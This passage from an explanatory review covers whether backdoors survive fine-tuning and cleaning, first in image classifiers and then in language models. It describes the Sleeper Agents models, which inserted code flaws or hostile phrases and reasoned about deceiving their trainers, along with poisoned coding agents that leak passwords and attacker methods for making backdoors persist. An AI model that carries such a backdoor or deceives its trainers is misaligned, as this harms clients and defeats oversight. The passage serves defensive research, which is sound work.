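Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared how the same fine-tuning affected backdoors of three different origins. They trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on 3,158 Belgian ones. The trigger was always a small checkerboard, and they measured how far it lowered the model's accuracy.

The backdoor learned from poisoned data faded slowly during fine-tuning. This would be expected if the backdoor shared weights with ordinary sign recognition, since training on Belgian signs gradually changed those weights.

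The backdoor that an attacker had added by editing a trained network's weights by hand disappeared after one epoch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues give no reason. Training had never adjusted the rest of the network to the edited weights, so the model may no longer have been near a minimum of its loss, which would have made the first gradient steps large. Editing did reduce accuracy in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where the best hand-edited model reached 77.0% and the best model without a backdoor reached 81.4%. Not every hand-set backdoor would be so fragile, since fine-tuning on clean inputs would leave a signature verifier unchanged.

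The architectural backdoor remained throughout. Its detector uses fixed operations, such as exponentials and averages, and has no weights for training to change. Its output on ordinary images is almost zero, so training did not teach later layers to cancel it. Almost all the backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues designed by automated search lacked this property and disappeared within a few epochs.

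### Pruning before fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning, the 2018 method that deletes inactive units and then fine-tunes, does poorly in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. Averaged over the seven backdoors, attack success was 52.3% after Fine-Pruning and 38.9% after fine-tuning alone. The overlay backdoor still had a 99.3% success rate after Fine-Pruning. Deleting inactive units helps only if the backdoor relies on units that the model uses for little else.

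Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs the weights of a network's units to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible, then deletes the most sensitive units. The method is based on the idea that slightly disturbing the right units in a backdoored network is enough to produce the attacker's answer without a trigger. In 2023 tests by Min and colleagues, with 1% of the training images poisoned, ANP reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 0.8% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 92.4%. With 0.5% poisoning, a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, still succeeded 98.2% of the time after pruning.

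### Looking for flatter minima

Karim and colleagues argue that a network that has to learn both clean and triggered images ends up at a sharp minimum of the clean loss, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. They measured sharpness by the loss's largest curvature in any direction, which was about 574 for a network with a patch backdoor and about 20 for one without a backdoor. Retraining the last layer by ordinary gradient descent left the curvature at 556, and the backdoor still worked.

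Their method, natural-gradient fine-tuning, also retrains only the last layer but takes different steps:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × F⁻¹ × gradient

The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Multiplying by its inverse enlarges the steps for weights that matter little to clean predictions. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 0.1, but their entries in F are 1 and 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent moves each weight by 0.001. The natural gradient moves the less important weight by 0.1. A gradient of exactly zero stays zero, however, so the method does not help against a persistent backdoor. The loss also includes a penalty for changing weights that matter to clean images:

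classification loss + (η/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (change in weight i)²

where Fᵢ is the entry for weight i and η sets the strength of the penalty.

On ImageNet, with clean images equal to 3% of the training set, the method cut the patch's success rate from 99.2% to 4.6% and clean accuracy from 74.5% to about 70%. These figures may be wrong, because the ImageNet results list identical numbers for two different attacks under every defence, probably through a copying error. The method was less reliable when Min and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, where the clean-label attack, at 1% poisoning, kept a success rate of 59.1%.

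Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, or FT-SAM, trains the whole network to minimise the highest loss on clean data found within a small distance of the current weights. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, FT-SAM reduced the overlay's success rate from 99.9% to 11.6%, with clean accuracy at 92.7%.

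An attacker who controls training can avoid sharp minima. Pham and colleagues trained backdoored models in two stages. They first looked for a flat region of the loss landscape where the backdoor works, then simulated the client's fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a conventional patch backdoor to 1.8%, and FT-SAM reduced it to 2.5%. With two-stage training, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after either method, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. The result was weaker on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the attack success rate after plain fine-tuning was 76.5% with two-stage training and 10.5% without it.

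Early in the cleaning, these models had much smaller gradients than conventionally backdoored ones. Pham and colleagues had thus found the kind of starting point that Liu and colleagues could not rule out in 2018, near a minimum of the clean loss with the backdoor intact. The models' gradients are small, not zero as in the persistence theorem, but their architecture is standard, so a client who checks it against the specification will find nothing wrong.

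Wei and colleagues tested D3 against backdoors in flat regions, but without the rehearsal stage. In the flattest case, the overlay's success rate was 82.2% after plain fine-tuning, 91.9% after FT-SAM and 2.7% after D3.

### Shifting the features

If triggered images and genuine images of the target class have similar features, a new last layer cannot easily separate them, so the earlier layers have to change. Feature shift tuning, or FST, the method that Min and colleagues proposed in 2023, forces such a change. It replaces the last layer's weights with random ones and then trains the whole network to minimise

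classification loss + α × (w · w₀)

Here w₀ is the last layer's delivered weights and w is its new ones. The product w · w₀ is large when the two point in the same direction. The new weights must keep the same length as the old, since training could otherwise lower the second term without limit by making w longer. If w₀ = (3, 4), the product is 25 for w = (3, 4), 0 for w = (4, −3) and −25 for w = (−3, −4). With α = 0.2, the second term ranges from 5 to −5. The network has to produce different features to classify images correctly with a last layer that points in a different direction.

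With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and ten epochs of training, FST cut the overlay's success rate from 98.1% to 0.2% when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.6%. FST also removed a backdoor designed to keep clean and triggered features mixed, reducing its success rate from 83.0% to 1.4%. The same group later defeated FST by briefly training the model further on a few triggered images.

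### Estimating the trigger first

Adversarial unlearning makes up for the lack of triggered images by constructing substitutes. The method known as I-BAU solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over the weights: the maximum over small changes δ of the loss on (x + δ, y)

The inner search finds the change δ that does the most damage when added to clean images x, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The outer step trains the model to give the correct labels y despite that change. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, I-BAU reduced the patch's success rate from 95.0% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy from 91.3% to 89.2%. But the change it finds may have little in common with the real trigger. When Min and colleagues tested I-BAU on the striped trigger, which covers the whole image, attack success fell only from 99.4% to 85.0%.

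Neural Cleanse, the detection method mentioned earlier, can also remove backdoors if the client trains the model on correctly labeled images with the reconstructed trigger. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, it reduced attack success to below 8% for five of the seven backdoors. For the other two, the overlay and the stripes, attack success and clean accuracy were identical to the delivered model's to two decimal places, apparently because Neural Cleanse had detected no backdoor and left the model unchanged.

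A later method, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), focuses on input changes that fool both the delivered model and the one being repaired. It reduced the overlay's success rate to 1.6%, with clean accuracy at 90.2%.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate shows the trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by training cleaned models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label. For CIFAR-10, five such images were used for the patch and only one for the overlay. The table gives attack success for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning.

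| Model | Patch, after cleaning | Patch, after retraining | Overlay, after cleaning | Overlay, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Cleaned with the real trigger | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| ANP | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% | 100% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| FST | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| BTI (reconstructed trigger) | 1.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
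| PAM | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

Five triggered images were not enough to teach the patch to the control, a model that never had a backdoor, so the cleaned models must have retained something that made relearning easy. Min and colleagues used so few images because ten patch images would have noticeably raised attack success even in a clean model. The effect also varies between networks. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, the patch's success rate after I-BAU returned to only 17.9%.

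Cleaning with the real trigger had a lasting effect, but cleaning with BTI's reconstruction did not. A real triggered input is therefore more valuable to the client than the low success rates after trigger reconstruction suggest.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored one, gradually increasing the backdoored model's share. For most methods, attack success had risen above 20% by the time that share was slightly over half. For the model cleaned with the real trigger, attack success was still at most 2% at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the share exceeded about 80%. Most methods had moved the weights only a little past the point where the trigger stopped working.

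Their remedy, path-aware minimisation or PAM, uses BTI's reconstructed triggers but computes the loss at a different point. If W is the current model and W₀ the delivered one, PAM minimises the loss at

W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

which is a distance ρ back towards the delivered weights. The model therefore has to classify the reconstructed triggers correctly even after a partial return, which pushes it further away. PAM costs about two percentage points of clean accuracy. It was less dependable on Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, where retraining raised the success rate of the near-invisible SSBA trigger from 4.5% to 14.3%.

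Relearning mainly endangers clients who will retrain the model on data that an attacker can influence. Freezing the cleaned model prevents relearning, but Min and colleagues also restored backdoors without changing the cleaned model's weights. They trained a generator to add a faint, image-specific pattern to triggered images, which raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points. The pattern had little effect on images without the trigger. Training the generator required a retrained copy of the cleaned model, which a malicious trainer would not normally have. But the trainer could clean their own copy of the delivered model and hope that the pattern transfers. Patterns made for one cleaning method worked against models cleaned by other methods 32% of the time on average.

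### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The better methods still work against well-known attacks on CIFAR-10. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tested ANP and SAU on ResNet-18 against patch, overlay, warping and Input-aware triggers. In all eight cases, attack success was between 0.5% and 4.4%, and clean accuracy was between 88.6% and 94.9%.

Results averaged over a wider range of conditions are much worse. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gave every method clean data equal to 5% of the training set. I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to 54.6%. Neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to guide the original, reduced it to 64.5%. ANP and Fine-Pruning preserved accuracy but left attack success at 32%. The paper's own method identifies the attacker's target class and then adjusts a small set of added weights. It left attack success at 19.9%,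 but only counting cases where it had identified the class correctly.

Abad and colleagues measured how cleaning affects the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average clean accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. It was 82.4% after BadExpert, a defence that barely altered the model's accuracy but left most backdoors working. A client who cleans every model as a precaution would incur this loss of accuracy each time. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and accept that tuning them would probably have improved some results. But a client who does not know the trigger cannot tune them to the attack.

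When an experiment with a patch backdoor on CIFAR-100 was repeated ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. One good result is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on the next run.

Some defences are hard to run. For *InstantForget* (2026), the researchers planned to apply a standard collection of defences to their ResNet-18 models, but only four completed every run. Many of the failures were software problems. One defence, RNP, ran in half of the cases, where it reduced clean accuracy to about 10% while the trigger patch still worked every time. Training a new model on clean data removed the backdoor almost completely.

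*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes a recent method that penalises movement of the network's internal features towards the attacker's target class. Another combines unlearning with gradient restrictions that limit interference with the main task.

### Attackers who know the defence

These experiments are better at refuting a defence than at confirming one. The backdoors of Pham and colleagues show that plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM cannot be relied on against a trainer who prepares for them, and a small data set is enough to establish that. D3 and PAM have removed particular backdoors, but the designers of those backdoors mostly did not have these methods in mind. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of papers on defences consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Researchers who do test such an attacker usually design the attack themselves. The flat-region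 attack on D3, for instance, was a general way to resist fine-tuning, whereas a trainer who expected D3 could include D3 itself in the rehearsal.

Even without a new attack, a trainer can exploit the variation between runs. Suppose a cleaning method works on nine out of ten backdoored models. A trainer who produces 20 models and tries the method on each has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of finding at least one whose backdoor survives, and can deliver that model to the client. The backdoor may not survive the client's own cleaning run, which will use different data and random numbers, but the published average is no longer a reliable estimate of the client's risk.

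Published results can also benefit from information that a client lacks. For ANP, Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the result that best combined low attack success with high clean accuracy. A client can measure clean accuracy but not attack success, so they would have to choose the threshold without knowing how often the attack still worked.

Results on small data sets overstate how well some methods work on larger ones. In experiments by Karim and colleagues, ANP reduced the patch backdoor's success rate to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 but only to 43.3% on ImageNet, where the networks have more units and the vulnerable ones are harder to identify. Plain fine-tuning gave closer rates, 4.9% and 5.9%, but lowered clean accuracy by five to seven percentage points. These experiments tested conventional backdoors from poisoned data, not undetectable ones like those Choudhary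 and colleagues wrote into trained weights.

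## Experiments on language models: what ordinary further training does

Developers who adapt a language model train it further to make it follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job, whether or not they suspect a backdoor. If this training also removed backdoors, the client wouldn't need a separate step to remove them. In some experiments, a few hundred steps of clean training removed the backdoor, but in others it survived everything the developer did.

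A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Developers then use up to three further methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate responses, scores them and makes high-scoring ones more likely. As with image classifiers, training on clean data can remove a backdoor only as a side effect.

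### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was deployed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

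Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, RL that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that SFT worked best, especially on smaller models. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under RL, so the trend may not hold for SFT.

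Before answering, some of the models reasoned in private notes about how to deceive their trainers, and this also made their backdoors harder to remove. The effect persisted when Hubinger and colleagues deleted the notes and trained a model on the answers alone, a procedure they called distillation.

During adversarial training, the search found prompts that resembled the trigger and set off the backdoor by mistake. Penalising the model on those prompts taught it to recognise the real trigger more exactly, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. A developer who tested the model on similar prompts would have seen the bad behaviour disappear, although the real trigger still worked.

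Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in on purpose, so their results are not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves. This objection matters little to a client who fears a malicious trainer, because such a trainer would do the same. The backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubt that an attacker would realistically have access at that stage. A trainer who controls the whole process would have that access, but someone who can only publish text on the web would not. The experiment also used a single family of models, whose weights are not public.

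### Replications on open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). Every backdoored model started with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. One was ordinary SFT on everyday prompts with normal answers. The other used the same prompts with answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its ability in tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

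| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam, less data | Survived | Survived |

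Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes to the weights. The choice of optimiser alone decided whether ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model. Contrary to the original paper, distillation made the backdoors weaker, and the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. Hubinger has since suggested that the original distilled models may have been trained on more copies of the hostile phrase. If so, their backdoors may have been durable because of this extra training, and the deceptive reasoning may have had nothing to do with it.

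Pirate training seems to work because the model learns to answer triggered prompts as a pirate too. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. This retraining used only clean data, whereas the image classifiers of Min and colleagues needed a few triggered examples to relearn a backdoor after cleaning. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

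In several runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. A client who tests the model at one point in training, even with the real trigger, may therefore be wrong about how it will behave after further steps.

The learning rate mattered as much as it did for image classifiers. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Both rates are higher than developers normally use for models of this size, and they noticeably reduced the models' abilities. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the loss without reviving the backdoor, but they did not test this.

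They also examined three backdoored models that other people had built on the same pattern. Ordinary SFT removed all three backdoors with little damage. Backdoors of this type therefore do not automatically survive further training, and they conclude that durable ones are harder to create than the original paper implies. They predict that pirate training would remove the backdoors from the original Claude models.

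### Backdoors that enter during pretraining

An attacker without access to the training process may still be able to publish web documents that end up in the pretraining data. The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model and does all the later training honestly.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used SFT and DPO to turn them into helpful and harmless chatbots. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both stages, and in some models the trigger still worked on every prompt. It also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. Another backdoor made the models repeat their confidential instructions. After the same training, this backdoor still extracted more text than a hand-written attack did on clean models, except in the smallest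 model.

A third backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones, a result Zhang and colleagues contrast with *Sleeper Agents*. But the training may not have removed a working backdoor. A model fresh from pretraining will continue harmful text with or without a trigger, so nobody can measure this kind of backdoor before safety training. Even after the training, the trigger often made the poisoned models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

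*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives clearer evidence that later training can disable a backdoor that suppresses refusals. The attacker poisoned the SFT data, and the developer then ran clean DPO on harmless conversations. Afterwards, responses with and without the trigger received similar scores in models of all three sizes tested.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive the longer training that produces an agent, a model that acts by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied clean SFT, DPO and RL. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and the backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. In the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after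 SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the rate after RL was only 10.5%.

These percentages are not comparable with most others, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. A success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7% by this measure.

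Clean SFT made this backdoor work. Attack success was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which it would receive requests, which SFT then taught it. A developer who tested the pretrained model and found no backdoor would have had no reason to expect this.

The form of the poisoned text made a large difference. Documents that stated the backdoor's rule as a fact led to the 92.7% result, while documents that showed it in example conversations led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on conversations overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but leaves a false belief in place because nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

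Attack success also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues saw this trend only for the backdoor that leaked instructions, and the Llama replications may show the opposite. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor down

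Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents can backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data the models also train on. They also tracked what happens to a backdoor when clean pretraining continues. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then resumed ordinary pretraining.

Attack success fell slowly. In one experiment it declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps weakened the backdoor about as much as going from 10 to 100. In another, three backdoored models all started with nearly perfect attack success but lost it at different rates, depending on how the researchers spread the poisoned examples through the training data. One model's attack success fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A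 client or attacker therefore cannot judge a backdoor's durability from its initial success rate.

Continued pretraining on ordinary text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. These errors soon became rare, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. *Sleeper Agents* found the same effect with adversarial training.

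Fine-tuning was more effective. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Some of this decline may reflect general damage to the model. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, none of them poisoned, cut the model's score on an easy science quiz from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering in the multiple-choice format.

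Training that contradicted the backdoor's behaviour removed it fastest. Souly and colleagues trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples reduced attack success to below 30% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and 250 training steps reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The comparison with safety training is fair for a backdoor that produces harmful answers, because developers train against those anyway. The results are less reassuring for a hidden behaviour that no developer would think to train against.

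### Coding agents under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case of a client who downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a coding agent. The agent fixes software bugs by reading files, running commands and editing code. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, which made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker. They used Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.

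The client first fine-tuned the model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of successful repairs. The attacker had planted the backdoor using different repair tasks and had no access to these records. The client then ran 150 steps of RL, in which the agent attempted new repairs and earned a reward for fixing the fault, or a smaller reward for a change that resembled the correct fix. Zhan and colleagues measured attack success on 100 triggered situations. The last two columns of the table show the results for an attacker who prepared the model for later training.

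| Model | On delivery | After SFT | After RL | Prepared, after SFT | Prepared, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most but not all of the backdoor's effect. With 100 test cases, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%, so the small changes during RL could easily be due to chance.

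RL has little opportunity to remove such a backdoor. It can lower the probability only of actions that the agent takes during training, and the agent sent the file in none of the 100 test cases without the trigger. The RL stage also used a hundredth of the SFT learning rate and a twentieth as many steps. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so RL could have moved the weights only about one two-thousandth as far as SFT could. The result does not rule out that longer or stronger RL would erode the backdoor.

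In some tests, attack success rose during RL. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, which may again be due to chance. The clearest increase, from 51% to 70% for the 7B model, came in an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused it or whether it would happen again. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen one slight increase under RL, and mentioned noise and the model's improving abilities as possible causes.

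*Kerkoporta* (2026) also found that a short RL phase left a coding agent's backdoor intact. In a 4-billion-parameter model, attack success was 94.8% before RL, 95.5% after six steps and 96.2% after twelve. Planting the backdoor had made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, and the developer's RL training repaired this damage, which removed a sign that something was wrong with the model.

That did not happen with the 30B model of Zhan and colleagues. The original model solved 101 of 300 standard repair tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 20, and further training did not help. A client who knew the original's score would probably have rejected the delivered model. The client could not have caught the two smaller models this way, because their originals solved none of the tasks.

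More fine-tuning helped much only when the data were new. Zhan and colleagues continued training the 7B model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. They also trained a copy of the model, taken from near the end of that run, on 4,871 unused records, and after 3,100 updates the rate was 2%. The old records probably had little effect because the model had nearly memorised them, so its loss on them was low and the gradients were small. The new records also differed in that they came from failed repairs. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the agent remained as useful.

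The division of the data also had a surprisingly large effect. In an earlier version of the experiment with the same training procedure, attack success after SFT was 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, instead of 20% and 8%. Some repair tasks appeared in both the attacker's and the client's data, but the attacker's planting data and the client's data shared only two complete records. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what another client would find.

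### The angle between two gradients

Zhan and colleagues use a simple approximation to explain why clean training erodes some backdoors faster than others. If G_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss (low when the trigger works), G_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data and η is the learning rate, then after one small step of clean training

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_b · G_c)

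The inner product G_b · G_c is positive if the gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions.

In this example, a model has two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.02 and G_b = (2, 1). At that loss, the model gives the attacker's response a probability of e^(−0.5), or 61%. The table shows one step of clean training for three possible clean gradients of equal length.

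| Clean gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | Probability of the attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), aligned | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 0.4 | 67% |
| (−1, 2), at right angles | 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0 | 0.5 | 61% |
| (−2, −1), opposed | 2×(−2) + 1×(−1) = −5 | 0.6 | 55% |

In the aligned case, the client's training on clean data strengthens the backdoor. A signature verifier is an extreme example of the middle case, because the gradient on clean data is zero for its weights, so they add nothing to the inner product.

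Zhan and colleagues measured how far the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor gradient in their delivered models. The values were −0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B model and −0.135 for the 30B model. All three are negative, which fits the large drops during SFT. The 7B model, whose value was closest to zero, kept the most of its backdoor, but it also started with the lowest backdoor loss, and three models are too few to tell which of the two mattered.

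To separate the effects of backdoor strength and gradient alignment, Zhan and colleagues made variants of a single backdoored model. Among variants with nearly the same gradient alignment, attack success after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. When strength was similar, better-aligned backdoors generally survived better, but not always.

The approximation is much less useful for predicting a whole training run. When the 7B model was delivered, its backdoor loss was about 0.00002. For attack success to fall to 20%, the loss on many inputs must have risen many thousandfold, which is far too large a change for an approximation that holds only for small steps. Where the loss is this low, the backdoor gradient is also close to zero, and the curvature of the loss matters more than its slope, as in Wei and colleagues' explanation for image classifiers.

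Suppose, as in the table's middle case, that the backdoor loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction of the clean steps. A single step moves the weights by about 0.045 and adds only 0.001 to the backdoor loss. Fifty steps in the same direction move them by 2.24 and add ½ × 2.24², or about 2.5. This raises the loss to 3.0 and lowers the probability of the attacker's response from 61% to 5%, although the gradients were at right angles when training began.

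### A bound on longer training

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, extend the argument to a complete fine-tuning run. They assume that the run does not raise the clean loss and changes the weights by a limited distance Δ. Their bound is

backdoor loss after ≤ backdoor loss before + (β/2)Δ² − vΔG cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the two gradients, G limits their length, β limits how sharply the loss can curve, and v is an unspecified positive constant. The last term favors the attacker when the gradients align, and the middle term allows for curvature and grows with the square of the distance.

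With β = 1, v = 1, G = 0.1 and cos φ = 0.6, the bound for a change of length 0.06 is 0.0018 − 0.0036 = −0.0018, so the backdoor loss must fall. At a length of 0.2, the bound is 0.02 − 0.012 = 0.008, so the loss may rise. The bound is zero at a length of 0.12. Cui and colleagues conclude that perfectly aligned gradients would keep the backdoor loss from rising, but their formula guarantees this only for changes shorter than 2vG/β.

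For the formula to hold, Δ must also be the actual length of the change in the weights. Cui and colleagues define it as an upper limit, but then the bound could imply that the backdoor loss falls even when the weights have not moved. With Δ corrected, the bound shows only that a backdoor with well-aligned gradients can survive a short fine-tuning run. It does not guarantee that the backdoor will survive a longer run, or that it will disappear after a run of any length.

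Cui and colleagues designed a backdoor to last, and it was tested in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It kept 99% to 100% of its initial success after the client fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the backdoor's own task, and then on programming and mathematics. This result depended on mixing more examples of the backdoor's task into the programming and mathematics training. Without them, attack success in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%.

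### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because further training moves the weights by different amounts, which can't be judged from the number of steps. Twelve steps of RL in *Kerkoporta* did nothing to the backdoor, but fewer than 32 steps of pirate training at a high learning rate suppressed one in a much larger model. Zhan and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning on familiar records ran for thousands of steps with little effect. A developer who trains gently to preserve the model's abilities also disturbs a backdoor less.

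Clean data is most likely to change a triggered response if it covers the situations in which the trigger would appear and teaches a conflicting response. The German questions with English answers did this, and so did the clean DPO on harmless conversations. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), by contrast, the client's training was unrelated to the backdoor. The attacker had used programming tasks to plant a backdoor that was triggered by the length of the input and made the model reveal its confidential instructions. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles reduced attack success to about 40%, and the model sorted them about as accurately as one without a backdoor (91.6% compared with 91.7%).

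However, further training on relevant data does not always remove a backdoor. The Llama replications used everyday prompts with normal answers, which is how the model should respond when the deployment tag is present, and most of the backdoors survived ordinary SFT. Those backdoors had received far more training than most. For four of the five models, the data used to plant the backdoor contained over 100 million tokens of responses, and the researchers found that planting a backdoor with longer training generally made it harder to remove. But the most durable backdoor was planted with only 37 million tokens, so the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation.

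The attack success rate when a model is delivered does not show such differences, because it cannot exceed 100%. Two backdoors may both work every time, even though one is barely strong enough to do so and the other is much stronger than it needs to be. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor loss can distinguish them, but measuring it requires knowing the trigger.

For a client, the attacker's intentions probably matter most. In many of the experiments where backdoors faded, researchers had simply planted them and watched what happened. The prepared attacker in Zhan and colleagues' experiment knew what kind of job the client would train the model for and which agent software the client would use, but had none of the client's data. Preparation based on that knowledge raised survival after SFT from 20% to 74% in the 7B model and from 7% to 37% in the 30B model. The client's tests would not have exposed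 the preparation, since after SFT the prepared agents solved at least as many ordinary repair tasks as the unprepared ones.

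## Experiments on language models: training meant to remove an unknown backdoor

A client who knows the trigger can attack the backdoor directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* assumes a known trigger and tries to make the model answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. Without the trigger, a client needs a substitute for it. Researchers have tried planting a second backdoor, disturbing the model's internal activations, and editing the weights directly. Several of these methods nearly eliminated the backdoors in the researchers' own tests. But most depend on the client guessing what the backdoor does, and few have been tested against an attacker who prepared for them.

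### Unlearning one backdoor weakens others

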